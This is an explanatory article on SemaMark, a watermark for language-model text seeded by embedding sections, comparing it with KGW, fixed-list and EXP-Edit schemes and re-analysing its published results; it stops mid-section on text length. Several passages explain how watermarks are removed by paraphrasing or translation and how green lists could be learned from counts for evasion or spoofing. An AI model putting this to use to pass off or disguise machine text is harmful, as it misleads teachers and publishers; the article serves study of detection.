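# SemaMark: a language-model watermark seeded by meaning instead of token hashes

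## Green-list watermarks and the problem of paraphrasing (2023)

SemaMark is a method for watermarking the text that a large language model writes. The watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers don't notice, but that a program with the right key can find by counting. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced SemaMark in *A Robust Semantics-based Watermark for Large Language Models against Paraphrasing* because the watermarks of early 2023 tend to weaken when somebody paraphrases the text. SemaMark keeps their general plan but replaces the method for choosing which words to favour at each step.

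People want watermarks to trace where a text came from, usually because they worry about fake news, fake reviews and machine-written schoolwork. Developers also want to keep machine text out of the data they use to train new models. Classifiers that try to spot machine writing from its style alone have wrongly flagged essays by non-native writers of English. Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, describe watermarking as a way to prove a text's origin, whereas classifiers can only predict it. The model's owner plants a known signal in its text, and the test checks only for that signal. The method therefore needs the owner's cooperation and can't show whether a text came from another model.

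### From logits to a green list

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 tokens or more. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(l(k)) / Σ exp(l(i))

Here l(k) is the logit of token k, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

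Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a scheme, usually abbreviated to KGW, that changes the logits before the model draws the next token. KGW puts the previous token through a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same random-looking number. The private version also includes a secret key in the input. The resulting number is the seed for a random-number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list with a share γ of the tokens and a red list with the rest. KGW then adds a constant δ to every green token's logit, and the model draws as usual. The lists don't depend on meaning, so "happy" may be green and "glad" red after one word, and the reverse after the next.

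With the common settings γ = 1/4 and δ = 2, the watermark raises the chance of a green token from 25% to 71% when the model has no preference among its candidates. When the model is 99% sure of a particular red token, as it might be of "Obama" after "Barack", that token still comes up at least 93% of the time. The watermark therefore mostly affects words where the model has a real choice. This protects the quality of the text, but it also means predictable passages, such as computer code or a memorised quotation, carry little signal.

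*A Watermark for Large Language Models* won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and much of the work that followed, including SemaMark, varies its method.

### Detection by counting

Detection doesn't require the language model. Anyone with the hash function and the key can recompute the green list at each position and check whether the token that follows is on it. If a text has L tokens and G of them are green, the test statistic is

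z = (G − γL) / √(Lγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count. For L = 200 and γ = 1/4, an ordinary text should have 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.12. A text with 90 green tokens has a surplus of 40, so z = 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which here means at least 75 green tokens. This threshold should wrongly flag about 3 ordinary texts in 100,000. In their tests on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, it detected 99.4% of watermarked outputs of about 200 tokens at γ = 1/4 and δ = 2, and 72.9% at δ = 1.

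The error rates rest on a bell-curve approximation, which understates the chance of a false positive far out in the tail. For 90 green tokens out of 200, it gives a probability of about 3 in 100 billion, while the exact binomial sum is some twenty times larger (still under one in a billion). *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a corrected test that uses the exact distribution. Repetition is a more practical problem. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time, so a human-written article about him could contain enough extra green tokens to look watermarked. Counting each repeated pair only once fixes this.

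### What a paraphrase does to the seed

The hash is the weak point because its output has to look random, so a slightly different input gives a different seed and an unrelated green list. Ren and colleagues measured this on 1,000 sequences by changing one number in the hash's input by 0.00001 and comparing the green lists before and after. With γ = 1/4, the lists shared 24.99% of their tokens on average, about the same as two independently drawn lists would.

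Replacing a word in KGW therefore weakens the watermark at two positions. The new word is green no more often than chance, and the word after it, though unchanged, is now checked against a different list. The damage grows with the length of the context, meaning the number of tokens that go into the hash. Suppose each token independently survives a paraphrase with probability 0.7. A token and its one-token context both survive 49% of the time (0.7²), while a token and its four-token context all survive only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Otherwise, the token is green no more often than chance, so z shrinks in the same proportion. The text that began at z = 6.5 drops to 3.2 with a one-token context and to 1.1 with a four-token one, both below the threshold.

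Real paraphrases often leave clumps of words unchanged, which preserves some of the watermark. Names, technical terms and stock phrases tend to survive whole, context included. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, defend watermarking on this basis, arguing that a paraphrase retains fragments of the original and that enough fragments make detection possible. When GPT-3.5 or Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, rewrote watermarked passages of about 200 tokens, detection got worse but stayed well above chance, and it recovered with longer passages. They also recruited 14 graduate students to remove the watermark by hand, with gift certificates for the best. The students did better than the machines, but on average the detector still caught their versions after about 800 tokens, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.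 Detection at that length is useful for long essays but doesn't help much with product reviews or social-media posts.

Rewording a finished text is easier than composing it, so a model that couldn't have written an essay may well be able to rephrase it. This weakens an argument in the original KGW paper that paraphrasing shouldn't matter much. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reasoned that an attacker must paraphrase with a weaker model and so accept worse text, since anyone with an equally strong model could write the text with it instead of using the watermarked model.

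### LeftHash, SelfHash and the fixed list

The reliability paper tests two versions of KGW that later authors, including Ren and colleagues, used as baselines. LeftHash, the original rule, computes the seed from the one token to the left. SelfHash has a context width of four, which *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) defines as the three preceding tokens plus the token about to appear. Because the seed depends partly on the token being chosen, the program tries the most likely candidates and favours those that are on the green list they help to seed.

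SelfHash hashes each of the four tokens separately and uses the smallest result, together with the hash of the new token, instead of combining all four into one sum. This makes it much more robust. Changing any one token breaks a rule that sums the whole context, but it affects a rule that takes the minimum only if it removes the token with the smallest hash or adds one with a smaller hash. In the model above, SelfHash keeps its match about 47% of the time, close to LeftHash's 49%. The 17% figure is for a plain hash of four preceding tokens, not SelfHash.

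A longer context makes the green lists harder to discover. With a one-token context, an outsider can collect a lot of output and work out the green list for "the" from the words that follow it unusually often. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that recovering every list by brute force takes |V|^(1+h) tokens, where |V| is the vocabulary size and h the context length. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens at h = 1, though the lists for the most common words could be recovered much sooner. At h = 4 it is about 3 × 10²³, which is impractical. But a longer context also increases what they call attack amplification, where one changed token scrambles several later lists (five, for a plain hash of five tokens). They recommend two or three tokens for plain hashes.

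Zhao and colleagues instead dropped the context altogether. Their watermark, Unigram, draws a single green list at the start and uses it at every step. An edit can then affect only the token it touches, and they prove that the scheme withstands twice as many edits as KGW. The options compare as follows in the same toy model, again starting with 90 green tokens out of 200.

| What sets the green list | Tokens still matched to their list | z after the paraphrase | Length needed for z = 4 |
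|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed list) | 70% | 4.6 | about 150 tokens |
| One preceding token (LeftHash) | 49% | 3.2 | about 310 tokens |
| Smallest of four hashes (SelfHash) | 47% | 3.1 | about 340 tokens |
| Plain hash of four preceding tokens | 17% | 1.1 | about 2,700 tokens |

The fixed list also survived paraphrasing better in experiments. Zhao and colleagues watermarked 200-token texts from LLaMA-7B with both schemes and had other models paraphrase them. They set the detection threshold so that 1% of unwatermarked texts were falsely flagged. On continuations of Wikipedia passages, KGW caught 56.5% of the texts that ChatGPT had rewritten, and the fixed list caught 86.6%. For texts rewritten by Dipper, the figures were 38.6% and 72.9%. On answers to Reddit questions, the gap after ChatGPT's rewriting was narrower, with 32.7% caught by KGW and 44.2% by the fixed list.

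A fixed list is also the easiest to learn, since every token of output is evidence about the same list. Zhao and colleagues tested this attack on their own scheme by collecting 0.7 million watermarked tokens and labelling as green any token that was more common there than in human text. They then replaced the words they had labelled green with red synonyms from a dictionary. The detector still worked fairly well, and the swaps made the prose much worse, raising its perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model) from 45 to about 189. They conclude that evasion is hard in practice. That seems too optimistic, because mechanical synonym replacement is one of the crudest ways to use a stolen list. An attacker could instead have a language model rewrite the text while steering it away from green words, or steer it towards them to pass off other text as watermarked (spoofing).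 Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, still describe the fixed list as highly robust but open to reverse engineering.

Short contexts also have a less obvious drawback. According to *AutoMark* (2026), a detector that counts each seed-token pair only once has fewer pairs to count when the context is one token or none, which can cancel part of the gain in robustness.

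So the seed should vary a great deal from place to place, or outsiders will learn the lists, but it should also stay the same when someone rewords the passage. A hash of tokens can't do both, because rewording changes the tokens. SemaMark tries to do both by basing the seed on a coarse reading of what the preceding tokens mean.

### Three ways to score a detector

How robust a watermark looks depends a good deal on how robustness is measured. Every detector gives each text a score and counts the text as watermarked if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more watermarked texts (a higher true-positive rate, or TPR) but also flags more unwatermarked ones (a higher false-positive rate, or FPR).

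ROC-AUC does not require a detection threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked watermarked text scores higher than a randomly picked unwatermarked one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. F1 combines the share of watermarked texts that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and best-threshold F1 uses whichever threshold turns out to give the highest value on the test data. TPR at 1% FPR is the share of watermarked texts caught when the threshold is set so that 1% of unwatermarked texts raise a false alarm.

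These measures can give very different impressions of the same detector. Suppose that unwatermarked texts score 0 on average and paraphrased watermarked texts score 2, both normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The ROC-AUC is 0.92, which sounds excellent. The best F1 is 0.84, also respectable, but the threshold that achieves it flags one in five unwatermarked texts. Reducing false alarms to 1% requires a threshold of 2.33, which is above the average watermarked score, and the detector then catches only 37% of the paraphrased watermarked texts.

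Zhao and colleagues report that after Dipper paraphrased the texts, KGW caught 73.8% of them at a 10% false positive rate (FPR) and 38.6% at 1%. Scores on unattacked text don't reveal this weakness. More recent tests show the same pattern. Schäfer and colleagues report that detection fell from 99.9% to 19.9% at a nominal 1% FPR after GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the text. The 1% figure is the relevant one for a teacher or a publisher, and even that rate may produce too many false accusations. Ren and colleagues evaluated SemaMark by ROC-AUC and best-threshold F1.

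## How SemaMark chooses its green lists (November 2023)

SemaMark's main change to the green-list method is to compute the seed from the embeddings of the preceding tokens instead of their hashes. An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that a neural network assigns to a token or passage, and passages with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors.

Suppose a model has just written "The city council voted late on Tuesday to close the old bridge to traffic until", and "spring", "March" and "further" are all plausible next tokens. Under LeftHash, the word "until" alone determines which of them are green. SemaMark reduces the last 15 tokens, here the whole fragment, to a whole number from 0 to 4 and uses it as the seed. If someone later changes "close" to "shut", the number and the green list should stay the same.

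### From fifteen tokens to one vector

Ren and colleagues take the embeddings from the host model, meaning the language model whose output they watermark. (SIR, a related watermark, runs a separate embedding model for this.) They then average the vectors of the last m tokens, giving more weight to the nearer ones:

P = Σ e(j) × (j + m/2) / (m² + m/2)

Here e(j) is the embedding of token j, and j runs from 1 for the farthest token to m for the nearest. With m = 15, the weight is (j + 7.5)/232.5. The nearest token, "Until", gets 9.7% of the total and the farthest, "The", gets 3.7%, while the last five words together get 44%. The printed formula has K in place of m, although K elsewhere stands for the number of sections on the ring. The K is almost certainly a mistake, because the formula as printed would average only four or five tokens, which contradicts the surrounding description.

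When the model adds a token, the new token gets 9.7% of the weight in the average, the oldest token drops out with its 3.7%, and the other fourteen lose 0.4 percentage points each. Only about a tenth of the average changes at each step, so the seed tends to stay the same for a run of tokens. A replaced word contributes to the next 15 seeds but never makes up more than a tenth of any of them, whereas under KGW's LeftHash it completely ruins the next seed and doesn't affect the rest.

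The window moves along with every token, so it can begin in the middle of one sentence and end in the middle of the next. SemStamp, by contrast, works with whole sentences. As Schäfer and colleagues describe it, the model writes a sentence, the program computes its embedding, and the model tries again if the embedding falls outside the permitted regions. SemaMark never rejects anything and can adjust every token, but a paraphrase that reorders clauses or splits a sentence changes which words share a window.

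### From a vector to a section of the ring

SemaMark can't use the averaged vector directly as the seed, because rewording nearly always changes it slightly. The earlier test showed that a change of 0.00001 in a single dimension is enough to produce an unrelated green list. When Ren and colleagues repeated that test but applied SemaMark's rounding before choosing each list, the two lists overlapped by 100%.

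The test shows that SemaMark needs some rounding, but not how well this particular rounding handles a paraphrase. That depends on how far the paraphrase moves the embedding. Swapping a word moves it much further than 0.00001, and almost any rounding would absorb a change that small.

Rounding each dimension of an embedding separately wouldn't keep the seed stable, because a change in any one rounded value changes the seed. Embeddings in OPT-2.7B, one of the two host models tested, have 2,560 dimensions. If each dimension independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing a rounding boundary, at least one would cross 92% of the time.

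SemaMark therefore reduces the whole vector to a single angle. A small neural network, a multilayer perceptron, takes the averaged vector and outputs two numbers, which the program treats as coordinates in a plane and scales so that the point lies on a circle of radius 1. Ren and colleagues call this circle the Normalized Embedding Ring, or NE-Ring. They divide it into K equal arcs, the sections, and use the number of the section as the seed:

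D(φ) = ⌊φK/2π⌋

The angle φ is in radians, and the brackets mean rounding down. The authors used K = 5 for OPT-2.7B and K = 4 for OPT-6.7B. With K = 5, each section covers 72 degrees, so the rule amounts to dividing the angle in degrees by 72 and dropping the fraction.

If the fragment about the bridge lands at 100 degrees, it belongs to section 1, since 100/72 is 1.39. A paraphrase that moves it to 120 degrees (1.67) leaves the green list unchanged. But a fragment at 140 degrees (1.94) that moves only 10 degrees, to 150 (2.08), enters section 2, which has an unrelated list. For a point that could be anywhere on the ring, the chance of crossing a boundary is the shift divided by the width of a section. With K = 5, that is 14% for a shift of 10 degrees and 28% for one of 20.

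Neighbouring sections share no more green tokens than distant ones, so the signal at a given position either survives intact or disappears. The watermark that Schäfer and colleagues proposed in 2026 instead changes its token preferences gradually as the meaning of the context shifts.

A stable seed also doesn't help with tokens that the paraphraser replaces. If "spring" was green and becomes "April", the new word is green only by chance, even when the section hasn't changed. This limits what SemaMark can achieve, and Schäfer and colleagues make the same criticism of most semantic watermarks. In the toy model from the previous section, where each token survives with probability 0.7, perfectly stable seeds would leave 70% of the tokens matched to their lists, the same as for the fixed-list watermark. If 80% of the seeds survive, 56% of the tokens still match, and z falls from 6.5 to 3.7, compared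 with 3.2 for LeftHash. In this model, SemaMark does better than LeftHash only if a section survives more often than a single word does.

### Training the network

An untrained network might send most passages to the same part of the ring. The seed would then rarely change, and SemaMark would become a fixed-list watermark, just as vulnerable to anyone who counts words. Ren and colleagues used contrastive learning to spread the points evenly around the ring while keeping them in place when the wording changes slightly.

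For each training step they run text through the host model, collect a batch of B averaged vectors, and make a copy of each with a little random (Gaussian) noise added. A vector and its noisy copy form a positive pair, which the network should place close together. All the other vectors in the batch count as negatives, which it should place far away. The loss for vector j is

L(j) = −log [ exp(sim(j, j⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(j, k)/τ) ]

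where j⁺ is the noisy copy, the sum runs over the other 2B − 1 vectors, and τ is a constant called the temperature. On a circle, the similarity sim is just the cosine of the angle between two points. It equals 1 for points in the same place and −1 for points on opposite sides.

The effect appears even in a batch of two vectors and their copies, with τ = 0.5. If all four points sit in the same place, the copy accounts for one of three equal terms in the sum, and the loss is log 3, or about 1.10. If each pair stays together but the two pairs move to opposite sides of the ring, the loss drops to 0.04. Separating a vector from its own copy would raise the loss again. Because the loss penalizes closeness between different vectors, it is lowest for a batch of thousands when they are spread evenly around the ring.

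The theory behind this comes from *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020). They proved that as the number of negatives grows without limit, the loss (after subtracting a constant that depends only on that number) splits into two terms. One is smallest when every positive pair coincides, and the other when the points are perfectly uniform, provided that a uniform arrangement is possible. They also trained networks to place each photo in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, on a circle. Contrastive training with 256 negatives spread the photos more evenly than ordinary training on category labels did, and it kept altered versions of the same photo close together. Wang and Isola point out, though, that with a finite set of training examples, no network can achieve both perfect uniformity and perfect matching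 of positive pairs.

SemaMark seems to have spread its points evenly around the ring. Ren and colleagues plotted their density after training and found it between 0.052 and 0.054 everywhere, so each of five sections should receive close to 20% of all passages. This is an average over many texts, and most of a single article on one subject could still fall in two or three sections.

The other half of the training is more doubtful, because the positive pairs are noisy copies and not paraphrases. Ren and colleagues argue that a paraphrase barely changes the embedding, so noise is a reasonable and much simpler substitute. But noise pushes a vector in random directions, while rewording probably pushes it in particular ones, such as from formal to casual or from active to passive. The network is never trained to match two wordings of the same sentence. The training also treats every passage from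 a different text as a negative, even if the two passages mean nearly the same thing.

### Detection with shifted seeds

To check a text, the detector recomputes the section at each position, looks up that section's green list and counts the tokens on it. Most detection errors occur in passages near a section boundary. As the window slides along the text, the point moves around the ring and at some token crosses into the next section. A paraphrase may shift this crossing a few tokens earlier or later, and the detector then checks the tokens in between against the wrong list.

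Ren and colleagues' remedy is Q-offset detection. The detector shifts the entire sequence of seeds by q positions relative to the tokens, computes z for every q from −Q to Q, and keeps the highest z as the score. With Q = 15, this makes 31 attempts per text. If the original text moved from section 1 to section 2 at the 50th token and the paraphrase moves at the 52nd, a shift of two lines them up again. But each attempt applies one shift to the whole text. If a paraphrase delays one crossing by two tokens and brings the next forward by three, no single shift corrects both.

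Taking the best of 31 scores raises the result for unwatermarked text too. If the scores were independent, the highest would average about 2 instead of 0, and it would exceed 4 in about 1 in 1,000 unwatermarked texts instead of 3 in 100,000. The real effect should be smaller because shifting the seeds by one position leaves most of them unchanged, so the scores are related. But the usual false-positive rate for z = 4 still doesn't apply, and anyone using the detector would have to set the threshold by testing it on real unwatermarked text.

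Ren and colleagues deal with the higher scores by adjusting γ in the detector. The green lists still contain 1/4 of the vocabulary when the model writes, but the detector calculates z as if they contained 1/3, a value the authors picked using a separate evaluation set. For a 200-token text, this raises the expected number of green tokens from 50 to 67.

The adjustment can affect ROC-AUC only because texts vary in length. If they were all the same length, it would lower every score without changing their order. For example, a text with 80 green tokens out of 200 scores higher than one with 66 out of 160 at γ = 1/4 (4.9 against 4.7), but lower at γ = 1/3 (2.0 against 2.1), because the higher γ gives more weight to the percentage of green tokens and less to the length.

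### Only four or five green lists

Since the section number is the seed, and the ring has four or five sections, SemaMark has only four or five green lists. KGW with a one-token context has one for each token in the vocabulary. Ren and colleagues present the even spread around the ring as protection against outsiders who work out the lists by counting words. This spread prevents the network from using one list nearly all the time, but it doesn't increase the number of lists.

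If each list is an independent random quarter of the vocabulary, the consequences are easy to calculate. These figures come from the design, not from experiments.

| | One list (fixed-list watermark) | Four lists (OPT-6.7B) | Five lists (OPT-2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the vocabulary that is never green | 75% | 32% | 24% |
| Chance that a 10-degree shift changes the list | 0% | 11% | 14% |
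| Chance that a section redrawn at random is the same one | 100% | 25% | 20% |

The first row follows from (3/4)⁴ and (3/4)⁵. With five lists and a vocabulary of 50,000, about 12,000 tokens are on none of the lists and are always red. At δ = 2, when the model has no strong preference among its candidates, a red token appears at 39% of its normal rate. Overall, a token on one list appears at 88% of its normal rate, and a token on two lists at 137%. An outsider could therefore sort words by how many lists they are on by comparing a large amount of watermarked text with ordinary text, without knowing the ring. In KGW these differences mostly average out, because each word is green after some words and red after others.

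This could be enough for spoofing. About 37% of the vocabulary is on at least two of the five lists. Text written only with those words would average about 47% green tokens, whatever sections its passages fell into. The watermarked text in the earlier example had 45% (90 of 200 tokens). Writing readable prose under that restriction is hard, and a real attacker would have to estimate the word groups from noisy counts. But a language model that only favoured those words could still produce part of the increase in green tokens.

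Having few lists also makes the watermark more robust, for a reason unrelated to meaning. Even if a paraphrase scrambled the sections so thoroughly that each one was effectively random, a quarter of the positions would still get their original list by chance with four sections, and a fifth would with five. A token-hash watermark could have the same advantage if its hash had only five possible outputs. So when SemaMark outperforms LeftHash, the improvement may come partly from the small number of lists and partly from the embeddings. Testing SemaMark against such a hash would separate the two effects.

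The false alarms from repetition that Kirchenbauer and colleagues warned about also become a bigger problem in SemaMark, because a repeat requires only the same token in the same section, rather than the same pair of words. If a 200-token text contains "the" ten times and there are five sections, at least five of those uses must repeat an earlier combination of section and token. Counting each combination only once would remove the distortion, but would also discard much of the text.

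### What the detector needs from the host model

Unlike KGW's detector, SemaMark's depends on the host model. It needs the model's embeddings, along with the trained network, to recompute the sections.

Ren and colleagues don't specify which layer of the host model supplies the embeddings. The input layer gives a token the same vector wherever it occurs, so the detector could work from the text and a lookup table. Deeper layers give vectors that also reflect everything before the token, including the user's prompt. Someone checking a suspicious essay rarely has the prompt, so with deeper layers the detector would compute somewhat different vectors from those the generator used, especially near the beginning. Ren and colleagues don't explain how their detector would handle this. They say the first few seeds may be unstable because fewer than m tokens are available, which suggests that the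 window itself doesn't reach back into the prompt. Missing prompts are also a problem for other watermarks. According to Schäfer and colleagues, UnbiasedWM's detector ideally needs an approximate reconstruction of the prompt.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge two limits. SemaMark works only for someone with access to the model's embeddings and logits, which rules out customers who only receive text from a commercial service. Each host model also needs its own trained network, because a network trained on one model's embeddings can't use another's. A company that replaced its model every few months would have to train a new network for each one, and keep the old networks and embeddings for as long as it wanted to recognise text from earlier versions.

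## What the authors' tests showed (published June 2024)

Ren and colleagues published their tests of SemaMark in June 2024 in the Findings of NAACL, a computational-linguistics conference. On two host models, SemaMark survived machine translation clearly better than three rival watermarks. Its advantage was smaller or uncertain in the other tests, and the experiments can't show how much of the advantage comes from seeding the watermark by meaning.

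### Texts, rivals and rewriters

The main tests used OPT-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, open models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. Each model received the first half of a news text from C4, a large collection of web pages, and continued it. Every result is based on at least 500 watermarked and 500 unwatermarked texts of 175 to 225 tokens. The green-list methods all used γ = 1/4 when generating text.

Two of the rivals were LeftHash and SelfHash. The third, EXP-Edit, has no green lists. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*. It uses a secret sequence of random numbers to draw each token, and the detector looks for the part of the sequence that best fits the text, allowing for inserted and deleted words. The random numbers don't depend on the preceding tokens, so replacing one word doesn't change the numbers used for the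 next. In the designers' own tests on OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, 35 tokens were enough for reliable detection even after random edits to 40–50% of them.

Ren and colleagues rewrote the watermarked texts in three ways. The mildest was Dipper, which in their example changed "with 7.2 seconds to go" to "with 7.2 seconds left" and kept most of the sentence. Translation into Chinese and back turned "officer safety" into "police security". They also used a prompt from the earlier reliability study of KGW to have GPT-3.5 rewrite every sentence in its own voice at roughly the same length.

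### Detection after rewriting

The table gives the ROC-AUC for each combination.

| Host model | Rewriting | LeftHash | SelfHash | EXP-Edit | SemaMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | None | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.980 | 0.995 |
| OPT-2.7B | Translation | 0.909 | 0.815 | 0.875 | 0.969 |
| OPT-2.7B | Dipper | 0.988 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.991 |
| OPT-2.7B | GPT-3.5 | 0.903 | 0.791 | 0.939 | 0.941 |
| OPT-6.7B | None | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.978 | 0.995 |
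| OPT-6.7B | Translation | 0.881 | 0.810 | 0.863 | 0.931 |
| OPT-6.7B | Dipper | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.987 |
| OPT-6.7B | GPT-3.5 | 0.899 | 0.791 | 0.900 | 0.938 |

SemaMark leads LeftHash in every test with rewriting except Dipper on OPT-6.7B, or five of the six. By best-threshold F1, however, it wins that test and loses the Dipper test on OPT-2.7B, so the two methods are probably about equal against Dipper.

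Dipper hardly affected any of the watermarks. This is surprising because Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that Dipper and GPT-3.5 lowered the AUC by 0.05 to 0.15 for texts of about 200 tokens, and Ren and colleagues say they used the same Dipper settings. SelfHash's results are also puzzling, since it did better than LeftHash against GPT-3.5 in the reliability study but much worse here. SemaMark's 0.15 lead over SelfHash on these models is therefore weak evidence that SemaMark is better.

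Ren and colleagues also tried translation on LLaMA-7B and LLaMA2-7B. Both models are barely larger than OPT-6.7B, so this is mainly a test of a different model family, though they present it as a test of larger models. SemaMark scored highest, with 0.846 on LLaMA-7B and 0.872 on LLaMA2-7B, but these scores are much lower than its scores on the OPT models. SelfHash came second with 0.838 and 0.841, and LeftHash scored 0.819 and 0.811.

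### Which leads are larger than chance?

An AUC from 500 texts on each side would come out slightly differently with another 500. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error, the typical size of this variation. With n texts on each side and an AUC of A, it is

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / n²}

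where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For A = 0.94 and n = 500, this gives 0.008. The difference between two such AUCs has a larger error, about 0.011, because both of them vary. Applying the formula to SemaMark's lead over the best rival in each test gives the following estimates.

| Rewriting | Host model | Best rival | SemaMark's lead | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | OPT-2.7B | LeftHash | 0.060 | 0.011 |
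| Translation | OPT-6.7B | LeftHash | 0.050 | 0.014 |
| Translation | LLaMA-7B | SelfHash | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| Translation | LLaMA2-7B | SelfHash | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| GPT-3.5 | OPT-2.7B | EXP-Edit | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| GPT-3.5 | OPT-6.7B | EXP-Edit | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Dipper | OPT-2.7B | LeftHash | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Dipper | OPT-6.7B | LeftHash | −0.003 | 0.005 |

SemaMark's lead is more than twice its standard error in three cases: after translation on both OPT models, and after GPT-3.5 on OPT-6.7B. Its lead on LLaMA2-7B is borderline. Against LeftHash alone, its leads of 0.038 and 0.039 after GPT-3.5 are each about three standard errors. Its lead over EXP-Edit after GPT-3.5 on OPT-2.7B, 0.0014 before rounding, is far too small to show a real difference.

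These estimates treat the texts for each method as separate samples. If all the methods continued the same prompts, a paired test would be more sensitive, as Hanley and McNeil point out, and might confirm some of the smaller leads. On the other hand, the formula accounts only for chance variation in the choice of texts. SemaMark draws its four or five green lists once and uses them for every text, so a lucky or unlucky draw affects all 500. Repeating the tests with several secret keys would show how much the draw affects the results, but Ren and colleagues don't report any repeats.

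They also don't report TPR at a low FPR, and F1 can't replace it. SemaMark's best F1 after GPT-3.5 on OPT-2.7B was 0.890. With equal numbers of watermarked and unwatermarked texts, a detector could score about that by catching 80% of the watermarked texts with no false alarms, or by catching all of them and wrongly flagging 25% of the others. A school could perhaps use the first detector but certainly not the second.

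### Effect on the text

Ren and colleagues assessed writing quality before any rewriting by using OPT-6.7B without a watermark to compute the text's perplexity. Text from OPT-2.7B had a perplexity of around 6 with or without a green-list watermark. On OPT-6.7B, SemaMark, LeftHash and SelfHash each raised perplexity by about 1, and EXP-Edit raised it by about 10.

The figure for EXP-Edit is odd, because Kuditipudi and colleagues designed it to leave the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. Ren and colleagues suggest that it harms the text by adjusting the logits of the whole vocabulary, but EXP-Edit changes only how the program draws from the probabilities. A more likely explanation is that the other methods ran with more cautious sampling settings, which favour predictable words and so lower perplexity. Those settings would also have weakened their watermarks,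 since a green list has little effect when the model has few likely words to choose from.

Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good writing, because repetitive text is easy to predict. One of the original texts in the paper's appendix, a summary of a soap opera, contains the phrase "his babies" seven times in one paragraph. SemaMark's perplexity results suggest that it harms text quality no more than LeftHash does, but human ratings would be better evidence.

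### The missing fixed-list test

Ren and colleagues attribute SemaMark's robustness to the stability of meaning, but having few green lists also helps. Separating the two effects requires comparing SemaMark with a watermark that also has few lists but doesn't choose them by meaning.

Ren and colleagues cite the fixed-list watermark, the simplest candidate, as an example of a scheme that outsiders could crack, but they didn't include it in their tests. It would have been easy to add, because SemaMark with K = 1 is a fixed-list watermark. They varied the window length m, the largest shift Q and the detector's γ, but reported no tests of different values of K.

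We can roughly estimate how a fixed list would have done from the results of Zhao and colleagues. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, then after ChatGPT rewrote the texts, the gap between the average watermarked and unwatermarked scores was 1.38 times as wide for the fixed list as for KGW on Wikipedia passages, and 1.16 times as wide on Reddit answers. Widening LeftHash's gap by the same factors gives an AUC of 0.93 to 0.96 after GPT-3.5 rewrites the text from either OPT model, a range that includes SemaMark's 0.94. The estimate is crude, partly because Zhao and colleagues used γ = 1/2, but it gives no reason to think that SemaMark is more robust than a fixed list.

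A second control would be LeftHash with a hash that has only five possible outputs. In the toy model where each token survives with probability 0.7, this would raise the share of tokens still matched to their lists from 49% to 53%. On the same bell-curve assumption, LeftHash's AUC on OPT-2.7B would rise from 0.903 to about 0.92 after GPT-3.5 paraphrasing, closing nearly half of SemaMark's lead. After translation, it would rise from 0.909 to about 0.93, closing less than a third of the lead. Chance matches between a few lists therefore probably can't explain all of SemaMark's lead.

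But the rest needn't come from meaning, because averaging 15 tokens would limit the effect of replacing a word even if each token had a random vector. A version of SemaMark with random vectors, but the same averaging and small number of lists, would test this. If it did just as well, the embeddings would be unnecessary for robustness.

The test of window length m doesn't show which account is right. On OPT-2.7B, the AUC tended to rise as m increased to 15 and then fluctuated. Ren and colleagues suggest that the rise stops because more distant tokens bring in more of the paraphrase's changes. The initial rise fits their account, since a longer passage should have a more stable meaning, but it fits the random-vector account equally well, since an average over more tokens is also harder to change.

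Only SemaMark was tested with Q-offset detection, which further complicates the comparison. Its AUC was much better with Q = 15 than without any shifting, and it fell again at higher values. Shifting the seeds wouldn't help LeftHash, because the hash of a different token gives an unrelated list, so leaving it out isn't unfair in itself. But any control with steady seeds, such as the random-vector version, would need Q-offset detection too.

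### Text length and the detector's γ

The choice of γ = 1/3 in the detector raises a different problem. Ren and colleagues found that this value worked best after Dipper and GPT-3.5, while performance after translation kept improving at still higher values. Since γ can affect the AUC only when texts differ in length, length must have influenced these results. With g = G/L as the share of green tokens, the formula for z becomes

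z = √L × (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ))

Raising γ from 1/4 to 1/3 lowers √L × (g − γ) by 1.18 for a 200-token text and by 1.02 for a 150-token text. The denominator is the same for every text, so shorter texts move up in the ranking.

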